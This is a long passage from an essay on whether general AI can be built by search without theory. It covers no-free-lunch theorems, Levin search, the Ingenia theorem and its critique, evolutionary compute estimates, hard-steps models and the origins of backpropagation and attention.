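Here *a* and *b* are any two search methods, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the scores a method finds in its first *m* tests, and a landscape is any assignment of scores to designs. On average over all landscapes, all methods find good scores equally often.

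Three designs that each score 0 or 1 give eight possible landscapes, few enough to check by hand. A method that tests two different designs finds at least one that scores 1 in six of the eight landscapes, whichever design it tests first and however it uses that score to choose the second.

The version for learning is similar. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that, for any level of error, every learning algorithm makes that much error in the same number of possible situations. Suppose a program has studied some labelled photographs and must answer "cat" or "not cat" for two new ones. There are four possible combinations of correct answers. Whatever the program answers, it gets both right in one of them, one right in two, and neither right in the last. The same is true of a program that ignored the labelled photographs. Only new photographs count, just as only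 new designs count in the search version. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) draws this parallel explicitly.

The theorems are correct, but they depend on averaging over all possible problems with equal weight. There are 29 to the power 27²⁸ ways to give each of the 27²⁸ strings a score from 0 to 28, and only 27²⁸ of these ways count the letters that match some target phrase. In nearly all the others, a string's score is unrelated to the scores of its neighbours. Letter-by-letter search gains enormously on the few problems where the score rises as a string gets closer to the target. The theorems require only that this gain is cancelled by small losses spread over the remaining problems, which nobody needs to solve.

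Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, gives the equivalent count for images. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible black-and-white pictures of nine pixels. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort them into two classes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For almost all of these sortings, a learner can do no better than memorise each picture with its label. But people want to know things like which pictures show cats, and cats share features such as whiskers and pointed ears. Roberts therefore calls averaging over all labellings "clearly silly".

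Smoothness is another kind of structure. *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) points out that problems of practical interest often have smooth error surfaces, and that gradient descent does better on these than simpler hill-climbing. On a smooth surface, a small step changes the error by a small, predictable amount, so the slope at one point gives information about the next.

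*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the theorems that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies a distribution of tasks. That is right, but it is no obstacle to building a machine with human breadth. Humans would also do no better than chance on random labellings, and Goertzel's measure of intelligence already assigns weights to different tasks.

The theorems support the theory-first side in one respect, since a method that beats chance must have an inductive bias that suits its problems, and that bias has to come from somewhere. But the bias works whether or not anyone knows why it suits those problems, as ReLU's bias toward simple functions did.

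### Levin's search

When there is no slope to follow, a searcher can still hope that the answer is simple. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to search through all programs, shortest first in effect, for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It uses self-delimiting programs and works in phases:

1. In phase *k*, run every program of *ℓ* bits, for each *ℓ* up to *k*, for 2^(*k* − *ℓ*) steps.
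2. Check whatever the programs print.
3. If nothing passes the check, go on to phase *k* + 1, which gives every program twice as long.

Shorter programs get more time, and the shares are small enough that phase *k* takes at most 2^*k* steps altogether. If some program of *ℓ* bits produces a solution, and the computer checks it, in *t* steps in total, the whole search takes at most about

4 × 2^*ℓ* × *t* steps.

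The search time grows in proportion to the program's running time *t*, but doubles with each extra bit of the program's length. On a computer doing a billion steps a second, the search for a 20-bit program that needs a million steps finishes in little more than an hour. The search for a 60-bit program with the same running time could take about 150 million years.

Levin's search would quickly find some phrases even with all-or-nothing feedback. Blind guessing needs 10⁴⁰ tries to find a string of 28 As, the same as for any other string of that length. But a very short program prints 28 As, and Levin's search would soon reach it. The line from *Hamlet* has no such short program in an ordinary programming language.

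Levin's search probably can't find general intelligence in practice either. Suppose someone can run 10²⁷ steps, or about 2⁹⁰, and each candidate must run for 10¹⁵ steps, or about 2⁵⁰, before its abilities can be judged. The formula then limits the search to programs of about 38 bits, which is less than five characters of text. Hardly anyone expects even a bare learning program to be that short. Levin's search also needs a quick way to check each candidate, and there is none for general intelligence.

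So with simplicity as the only guide, the search is hopeless at present. The formula also shows how much theory can help. If a better programming language or a sound principle shortens the program by ten bits, the search takes about a thousandth of the time. But Levin's method treats a program with one wrong instruction as a complete failure and doesn't use it to guide the search. The formula therefore gives the search time for cases where near misses are worthless or nobody measures them.

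### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that even excellent data and free choice of method don't help. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone can feasibly recreate it by machine learning, and offer a proof.

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*. Each example is a pair: a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, the task is to find a program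 *A* of at most *K* bits for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

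The bar for success is very low. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, a program that succeeds 25.01 per cent of the time is good enough. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

A problem is intractable if no method solves it in a time that grows only as some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^*n* needs about 10³⁰. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues link it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples of *n*-bit strings, each with the label 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

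- Some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most *k* bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1 − δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. For long strings, that is practically a coin toss.

The question is which. It sounds easy, since the two cases could hardly be further apart, but van Rooij and colleagues draw on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

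1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and let *K* = *k*.
3. Run the method many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does. The promise excludes anything in between, so this answer is very probably right.
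5. The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they say the same of single capacities such as language and perception. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly make the pieces and put them together, building the whole would be tractable, which contradicts the theorem.

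The result depends on an unproved assumption related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 blog post, treats that question as unsettled. But most computer scientists believe the conjecture, and the proof has a more serious problem.

### Whose behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, noticed that *D* changes meaning during the argument. It is the distribution of human situations and behaviours in the informal problem, but any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in the proof. The second step of the argument needs the wider meaning because the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour quickly could fail completely on those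 strings, in which case the third and fourth steps don't work.

The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind. Researchers have known for decades that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so that the output looks random. A short program can label inputs using such a function, but someone who sees only the inputs and labels could predict new labels no better than coin tosses.

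Guerzhoy also showed what follows if one ignores the difference. The proof refers to people only in the name of the distribution, so one can replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet, which neural networks do well. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that takes a few lines of code.

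The same gap between the worst case and the case at hand appears elsewhere in the theory of neural networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Engineers can still train networks with billions of parameters because they don't need a method that works on every possible set of examples.

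As it stands, the theorem does not apply to human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists and that Ingenia can use any possible learning method without first having to find it. One of these methods ignores the data and prints that program. It solves the problem for human behaviour at once, though it is useless for anything else. Nobody knows which method it is, so the real difficulty for engineers is finding a method with a suitable bias. The theorem leaves out this difficulty by giving Ingenia every method.

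In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues do answer the more general objection that existing AI systems seem quite human-like. They reply that careful tests keep exposing errors, and that however much such systems improve, they will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". They also allow that short situations may be manageable. An intractability result has no bearing on any particular length, so success on today's tests can't strictly refute the theorem, but the theorem also gives no reason to expect trouble at the lengths people deal with. A further difficulty is that the theorem concerns systems that can't beat chance even slightly, while a system that makes a great many errors can still be far better than chance.

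According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij make the point that the proof uses only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, not completely arbitrary ones. This is the closest thing to an answer about the change in meaning itself. Guerzhoy replies that the restriction excludes very little, since it permits "people" who speak in strings of characters that no person would ever produce.

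No repaired proof seems to have appeared. Guerzhoy published his criticism in 2026 in the same journal as the original. In a survey of sceptical arguments that year, Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, discusses the theorem and its flaw but no corrected version. He thinks a repair would have to get past several obstacles:

- Someone would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour that is precise enough to prove things about.
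- The proof would have to deal with learning methods whose biases happen to suit that behaviour.
- If it relied on some unlearnable part of what people do, that part would have to matter. People can encrypt a message with a secret random key, for instance, and no program could predict the result without the key, but this is hardly a failure of intelligence.

One might also repair the argument by claiming that typical cases are hard, rather than the worst ones. Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* shows that the learning problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that predicts data well is hard on average exactly when NP problems in general are. Nobody has proved that NP problems are hard on average, and even a proof would apply to typical cases as a mathematician defines them, not to human conduct.

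In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use the physics of complex systems to defend their earlier claim that nobody can model human thinking well enough. This argument does not depend on the Ingenia Theorem and does not repair it. It concerns the difficulty of modelling people more than the difficulty of finding another design that can do what they do.

### Counting arguments

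Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that many claims that a small target makes a search hopeless share one mistake. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any are useful, and conclude that no useful protein could have arisen without a designer. Gyges compares this to proving that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Creationists assume that a protein must arise in a single leap, but evolution proceeds in steps and keeps the ones that help.

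Gyges finds the same mistake in the use of the no-free-lunch theorems to show that optimisation can't work, in van Rooij and colleagues' argument for the Ingenia Theorem, and in the argument that AI will almost certainly be hostile because most possible minds would be. The comparison is good for the first and last, but only partly right for the Ingenia Theorem. Gyges takes the theorem's core to be the number of possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation, about 10²⁷⁰. But that number only illustrates the conclusion. The proof reduces one problem to another and doesn't use the number, so the fact that nobody samples conversations at random is not a good reason to reject the theorem.

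These arguments all consider a class that is far too wide. The creationist argument averages over all sequences, the no-free-lunch theorems average over all problems, and the Ingenia Theorem requires success on all distributions that a computer can sample. Each result is then applied to a single case that no one picked from that class at random. A count is relevant only when combined with a claim about the search process: that it picks evenly, that its biases point the wrong way, or that it gets no feedback when it is getting closer.

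The small-target argument needs such an addition too, and premise 4, that only an understanding of intelligence can guide the search, is meant to supply it. But refuting this argument doesn't show that the search can succeed. Gyges writes that the size of a landscape doesn't matter, "only that the landscape is smooth enough" to climb. Biologists have evidence of this smoothness for proteins. The proteins with which people see red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent alike, so one is easy to reach from the other. The smoothness of the landscape for minds has to be shown separately.

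### When the slope runs out

Yudkowsky's telephone number had no slope, and some natural problems have none either. Imagine 100 switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of certain secret switches are up. You want to find out which switches matter, and you can see whether the lamp is on in as many random settings as you like. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible answers. If you have found every secret switch except one, your predictions will be right exactly half the time, the same as if you knew nothing, because the missing switch is up in half the settings and reverses the answer whenever it is up.

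Adjusting guesses and scoring them by how well they predict the lamp makes no progress here, however long it continues. Yet the problem is easy for someone who knows a little algebra. Each setting gives one equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A little over 100 settings are usually enough, and a computer solves the equations in about a million steps. The theory-first view depends on cases like this, where experiments show no sign of progress until the design is complete and the right idea cuts the work from 10³⁰ steps to 10⁶.

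Theory may help less when the hidden target has less structure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* considers searching for a hidden circuit of modest size instead of a set of switches. The obvious method is to try circuits one by one. The commenter thinks the problem is probably hard, but says that proving this would require a reduction from a problem already known to be hard.

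A landscape can also slope for a while and then go flat, which is more troubling than a plain with a single spike. Suppose the computer gets letter-by-letter feedback on the first half of the *Hamlet* line, but none on the second half until all 14 letters are right. It completes the first half in under 100 rounds, then needs about 10²⁰ more to complete the second. Anyone who extrapolated from the early progress would badly underestimate the time remaining. Van Rooij and colleagues quote a similar worry from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who asked in 2020 whether the hill that AI is climbing "is the right hill".

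A sudden jump in test scores is weak evidence that general intelligence lies beyond a flat stretch, because the scoring can create the jump. If each letter of a 28-letter phrase is right with probability *p*, the whole phrase is right with probability *p*²⁸. As *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of a perfect phrase goes from 0.2 per cent to 5 per cent to 75 per cent. A test that gives marks only for perfect phrases therefore makes steady progress look like a leap. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves cite a finding that apparent leaps in language models' abilities are often products of the researcher's choice of metric. A jump would count as evidence of flatness only if it also appeared on fine-grained measures, including some that researchers had chosen beforehand.

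A better test is to damage a working system a little at a time, by removing parts or undoing some of its training. If performance drops to nothing at the first small change, whatever part is removed, then nearby designs don't work at all. If it declines gradually, then performance rises gradually toward the working design, at least from designs close to it. That wouldn't prove that the gradual rise begins where builders start, so they would also need to examine the systems made along the way.

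Researchers can also learn from how fast the effort grows as the task gets harder. Adding a twenty-ninth letter to the phrase multiplies the number of blind guesses needed by 27, but with letter-by-letter feedback it adds less than one round. Researchers could make tasks longer or more varied in small steps and record how much extra computing and experiment each step takes. If the effort kept multiplying by a large factor while partial scores stayed at chance, and this happened with several quite different methods, there would be a strong case that the small target makes the search hopeless. A stall with one method would be much weaker evidence, because engineers can change the search by choosing another test or another kind of building block, as the Wrights did when they stopped judging whole gliders and began measuring the lift of small metal wings.

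## What does the evolution of human intelligence show?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any theory of it. Animals varied, and some left more offspring than others, over several hundred million years. So a theory is not necessary, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2008. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a bolder conclusion. Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, engineers probably can too, before long. Moravec compared AI researchers to people before the aeroplane, who could tell from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible.

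Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways to argue from the evolution of human intelligence that engineers could build general intelligence. The first is that engineers might rerun something like evolution on a fast enough computer, so it matters how much computation that would take. The second is that evolution's success might show that the problem is fairly easy, so engineers will solve it in their own way. This second argument requires some confidence in engineers, which has to be based on something other than evolution. Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

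### The price of a rerun

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put a price on the rerun. She wanted to know how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, was all the computation that animal nervous systems performed on the way to humans. She made three rough assumptions:

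- Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, which is about how many nematodes (tiny worms) there are today.
- The average animal's nervous system did as much as a nematode's, or about 10,000 FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra thought that training with the methods of 2020 would probably take less than this, with a 10 per cent chance that it would take about this much and another 10 per cent that it would take more. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her disputed assumptions have mostly held up but that such a late date no longer seems plausible.

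No company has come close to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026, though their makers have not published a figure. The evolution anchor is about 80 trillion times larger than that estimate. Training runs for the largest language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the anchor in another 20 years. Nesov expects slower growth, to 2.2 × 10²⁹ by 2031.

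By Cotra's figures, animals performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. She made the same comparison with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Its training took less computation than one second of evolution, so if engineers' methods were only as efficient as natural selection, it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Language models have an advantage that early animals lacked, because they learn from text written by people who had already evolved. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that engineers need far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce many abilities that took animals a long time to evolve.

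Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why evolution was wasteful. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against intelligence. Much of the selection on Earth went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution kept producing the same lethal mutations. An engineer who selected only for intelligence could avoid most of this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would be more efficient by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

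A simulation of evolution would also have to include an environment for the animals to live in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates that include the computation this would take. One is 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and another, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much detail is necessary, and think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. If they are right, the builder has to know which problems the environment should pose, so even rerunning evolution would be computationally feasible only with a partial theory.

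### A short recipe can be hard to find

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if each connection took only one bit to specify, the genome could specify at most 0.006 per cent of them. DNA must therefore contain general rules for growing a brain that learns, while growth and experience determine the details. Goertzel hoped experience would do much the same for a machine.

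However, a design of limited length can still take a great deal of work to find. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated very roughly that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been a blind guess at a new design, 10⁴⁰ guesses would have been about enough to find Dawkins's line from *Hamlet*, a target of 133 bits. They could hardly have produced even a small part of the half a billion bits that Adami and LaBar estimate for human DNA. Baum concluded that evolution can't have searched by brute force.

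Cotra also considered the possibility that a transformative model might need only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. She doubted that researchers could quickly design such a system. To do as much computing as a brain, it would have to use each parameter in millions of operations at every step, compared with between 1 and 100 in ordinary networks. Researchers would have to learn how DNA directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good. Even if they had a suitable format, she added, nobody knew whether gradient descent could find the right 750 megabytes.

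### Observers only see success

Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence. In both scenarios, all intelligent beings will find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

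A smaller example shows what is in dispute. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and you start out equally confident that intelligence evolves on 500 of them or on 1. If an astronomer picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there, that would be 500 times as likely if intelligence evolves easily, and you should become 99.8 per cent confident that it does. But nobody picked Earth at random. There are two well-known rules for reasoning about your own existence, and they disagree:

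- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether there are 500 such planets or 1. You learn nothing from being on one, and your confidence stays at 50 per cent.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If every successful planet has the same number of observers, there are 500 times as many when intelligence evolves easily. Your confidence rises to 99.8 per cent.

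The second rule supports the argument from evolution almost too strongly. In the original scenarios, it favours Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which hardly any discovery in biology could outweigh. It also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one. Shulman and Bostrom note that defenders of the rule can accept such results. The first rule is safer for anyone who thinks the answer should depend more on biology. Under that rule, the mere fact that humans evolved is no evidence that their evolution was easy.

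General intelligence did arise without a theory, so none of this affects the existence proof, but it does affect how much computation a rerun of evolution would need. Cotra counted the computation on one planet. If only one such planet in a million produces general intelligence, a rerun would have to cover a million Earths on average, which raises the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. This increase is the top of the range that Ege Erdil, one of the critics listed in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, gave for this effect.

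Luck is also a limited substitute for a smooth path. Blind guessing on one planet can supply about 133 bits. Having 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets multiplies the number of guesses by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which adds only about 3,300 bits. If finding a mind takes more than that total, gradual improvement must have supplied the rest, even in Hard Intelligence.

### An easy module and a hard one

In the LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the user Squark conjectures that designing general intelligence from scratch is computationally intractable, and that evolution managed it only by luck, because an infinite universe contains planets where extremely improbable things happen.

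Squark's conjecture starts from an analogy with NP-complete problems. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the others, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A general intelligence would also be a "magic wand", because you could give it any problem. Squark therefore guesses that intelligent programs have high Levin complexity (a program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time), so Levin's search would take far too long to find them. If Squark is right, theorists would be no better off than tinkerers, because their computing power is also limited.

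Squark saw a difficulty in the timing. When a planet needs several lucky steps, they tend to be spread evenly over the time available, and this seemed to fit badly with a lucky step somewhere between chimpanzees and humans. So the post divides intelligence into two modules. The easy one, E, improves by ordinary selection. The hard one, H, contains most of the complexity:

1. At first an early version of E works with a crude substitute for H, a rule of thumb that copes with a narrow range of problems.
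2. H then appears "out of the blue" by luck and replaces the substitute.
3. Ordinary selection quickly improves E to take advantage of H, which is why humans developed so fast.

Engineers would then have to copy H from the human brain, and could improve only E.

Several commenters criticized the analogy. One observed that random sequences have the greatest possible complexity, yet anyone can produce one by tossing a coin. Squark answered that the post meant Levin's measure of complexity, but random sequences score high on that too. A search is hard when few designs work, and high complexity doesn't establish that few do. Another commenter noted that people routinely find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve perfectly, such as finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities, and human-level intelligence doesn't have to be perfect either. Squark mostly agreed, but thought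 that a proof of hardness would still be some evidence. There is no such proof, and Squark had only guessed at a link between complexity and intelligence.

Others objected that the programs of the time could beat people at chess and schedule deliveries for a large company, but struggled to recognise objects in a jungle or control limbs, which wolves and chimpanzees do well. If H is what separates humans from chimpanzees, the abilities of a chimpanzee should have been easier to program. Squark replied that there was more reason to believe in a hard step than to place it between chimpanzees and humans. This reply saves the conjecture but makes it harder to test. Neural networks have since become good at recognising objects, and nobody had to copy a module from a brain to build them.

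One commenter pointed out that evolution may have had to get lucky only once, but embryos repeatedly turn a few tens of thousands of genes into a thinking brain, so people can study the process. This is a good reply to anyone who says that machines will never think, but Squark had already allowed for reverse-engineering the brain, and the conjecture is only about designing a mind without doing so.

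Squark later added a note that called the post's treatment of observation selection "unforgivably oversimplified" and recommended Shulman and Bostrom's paper. The conjecture describes one way evolution could have succeeded by luck, but the analogy gives little reason to think it did.

### Crows and octopuses

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should look for evidence outside our own ancestry. The ancestors of an intelligent species must have had whatever that species needed, however unlikely it was, but other animals need not have it. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way by sound. People could have evolved without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth is evidence of how often it evolves. If you initially thought it equally likely to appear on 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it here makes the second possibility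 100 times as likely as the first.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Evolution thus arrived at complex learning and tool use several times from very modest beginnings. (Chimpanzees are less useful here despite being cleverer. They share most of our ancestry, so they may have inherited their abilities from the same lucky ancestors.)

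This is strong evidence against the idea that the whole way from worm to human was hard. But luck could still have played a part in three places:

- The shared ancestor may have had something rare. Eyes evolved in many lines of animals, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Neurons could be a similar case.
- Crows and octopuses may think in ways that, like the methods of chess programs, don't lead any further.
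- No other living animal has reached human level, so the last stretch may have been the hard one.

The third possibility is less worrying than it looks. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually does this, it will usually be the only intelligent species, even where intelligence evolves easily.

### How many lucky steps?

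The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests it depended on luck. Nobody can calculate how long evolution needs on average to produce intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why this should match how long a planet can support life, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, Carter thought, humans would have appeared much earlier. So it is probably much longer, which would mean that most planets like Earth stop being habitable before intelligence evolves. He proposed that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable.

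If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the planets that succeed before their time *T* runs out, the share that have done so by time *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so humans appeared after 80 per cent of that time. If evolving intelligence took one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so at least this early. With seven hard steps the share falls to 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, with 20 to about 1 per cent, and with 100 to one in 5 billion. Human evolution may therefore have depended on luck at a few steps, but it can't have done so throughout.

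The formula has no term for the difficulty of the steps because difficulty cancels out. Hanson explained this with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Yet among people who finish within the hour, each of those three takes roughly a quarter of an hour on average. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years. The timing therefore limits the number of lucky steps, but any one of them could have been as improbable as Squark imagines.

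It also gives some idea of when the steps happened. A few steps spread over billions of years are unlikely to fall close together, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They add that the method can miss another kind of luck. Nervous systems might appear quickly on most planets, but hardly any might be of a type that can evolve into a human brain, and the first type to appear might crowd out the rest. Most planets would then never evolve such a brain, and the timing of evolution on those that did would look normal.

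Carter's argument also assumes that Earth's environment didn't delay human evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggesting that Earth was unfit for humans, and for some of the steps leading to them, during most of its history. For instance, complex animals may have had to wait until photosynthesis had added enough oxygen to the air. If so, each step could have been likely once conditions allowed it, and humans would still have evolved late.

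The paper, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that these fit Carter's model rather well. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by only a factor of two or three. But a step can look unique without being improbable. The first species to take it may have left no opportunity for others, or others may have taken it and died out. For example, an ancestor of the plants turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. Biologists long believed this had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are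 known, and if they had died out early, we would probably not know of them.

Mills and colleagues make a similar case about humans. Other animals show at least the beginnings of most human mental abilities, and Neanderthals may have been a second species with human-like intelligence, which our ancestors perhaps drove to extinction. Mills and colleagues offer these as possible explanations and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes a possible test. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find planets with atmospheres like those of every stage in Earth's history. Such a survey could show that oxygen-rich air is common, but it would provide much less evidence about how common intelligence is.

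For AI, though, the first four candidates hardly matter. Engineers have electricity and computers, so they don't need to reinvent the cell or wait for oxygen. Even if all four took enormous luck, building a mind could still be fairly easy. Luck would matter to engineers if evolution needed it to produce the first neurons or to get from apes to humans. Computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons quite well, though they may be missing something important.

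The evolution from apes to humans took surprisingly few trials. Before farming, our ancestors never numbered more than about 10 million at once. With a new generation every 20 years, that makes at most 3 trillion lives in 6 million years, enough for blind guessing to hit a target of about 41 bits. If the path from apes to humans was smooth, this small number is encouraging for anyone hoping to find another. But if one lucky mutation made the difference, the number only reflects how long our ancestors happened to wait for it.

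## How much theory went into deep learning?

The engineers who built today's language models had pieces of several theories, whereas evolution had none. A typical model combines backpropagation, attention, residual connections, normalisation, an optimiser, training on next-word prediction, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Theory contributed much more to some of these than to others.

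### Backpropagation

Gradient descent requires knowing how the error changes with each parameter. Backpropagation finds all these slopes with one ordinary run of the network and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three runs. The more obvious method, nudging each parameter and running the network again, would take about a billion runs per step for a network with a billion parameters.

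Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. If the error rises by 3 for each unit increase in a layer's output, and that output rises by 2 for each unit increase in a parameter, the error rises by 6 for each unit increase in the parameter. The computer starts at the error and works back through the layers, reusing the rate it finds for each output to calculate the rates for everything that feeds into that output.

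This ingredient came entirely from mathematics. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986. But they had no proof that following the slopes would lead to a good solution. They acknowledged that training could get stuck in a poor one but reported that in their experience it rarely did. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that it is still unclear why such simple methods are enough to train such complicated networks.

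### Attention, residual connections and normalisation

Attention began as a hunch about translation. Neural translators in 2014 squeezed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suspected that this was a bottleneck, so they let the network look back at all the original words and decide how much weight to give each one. Translation improved, especially for long sentences. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around this mechanism. In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a "query" and a "key", which are lists of *d* numbers. The weight that one token gives another is proportional to

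exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*),

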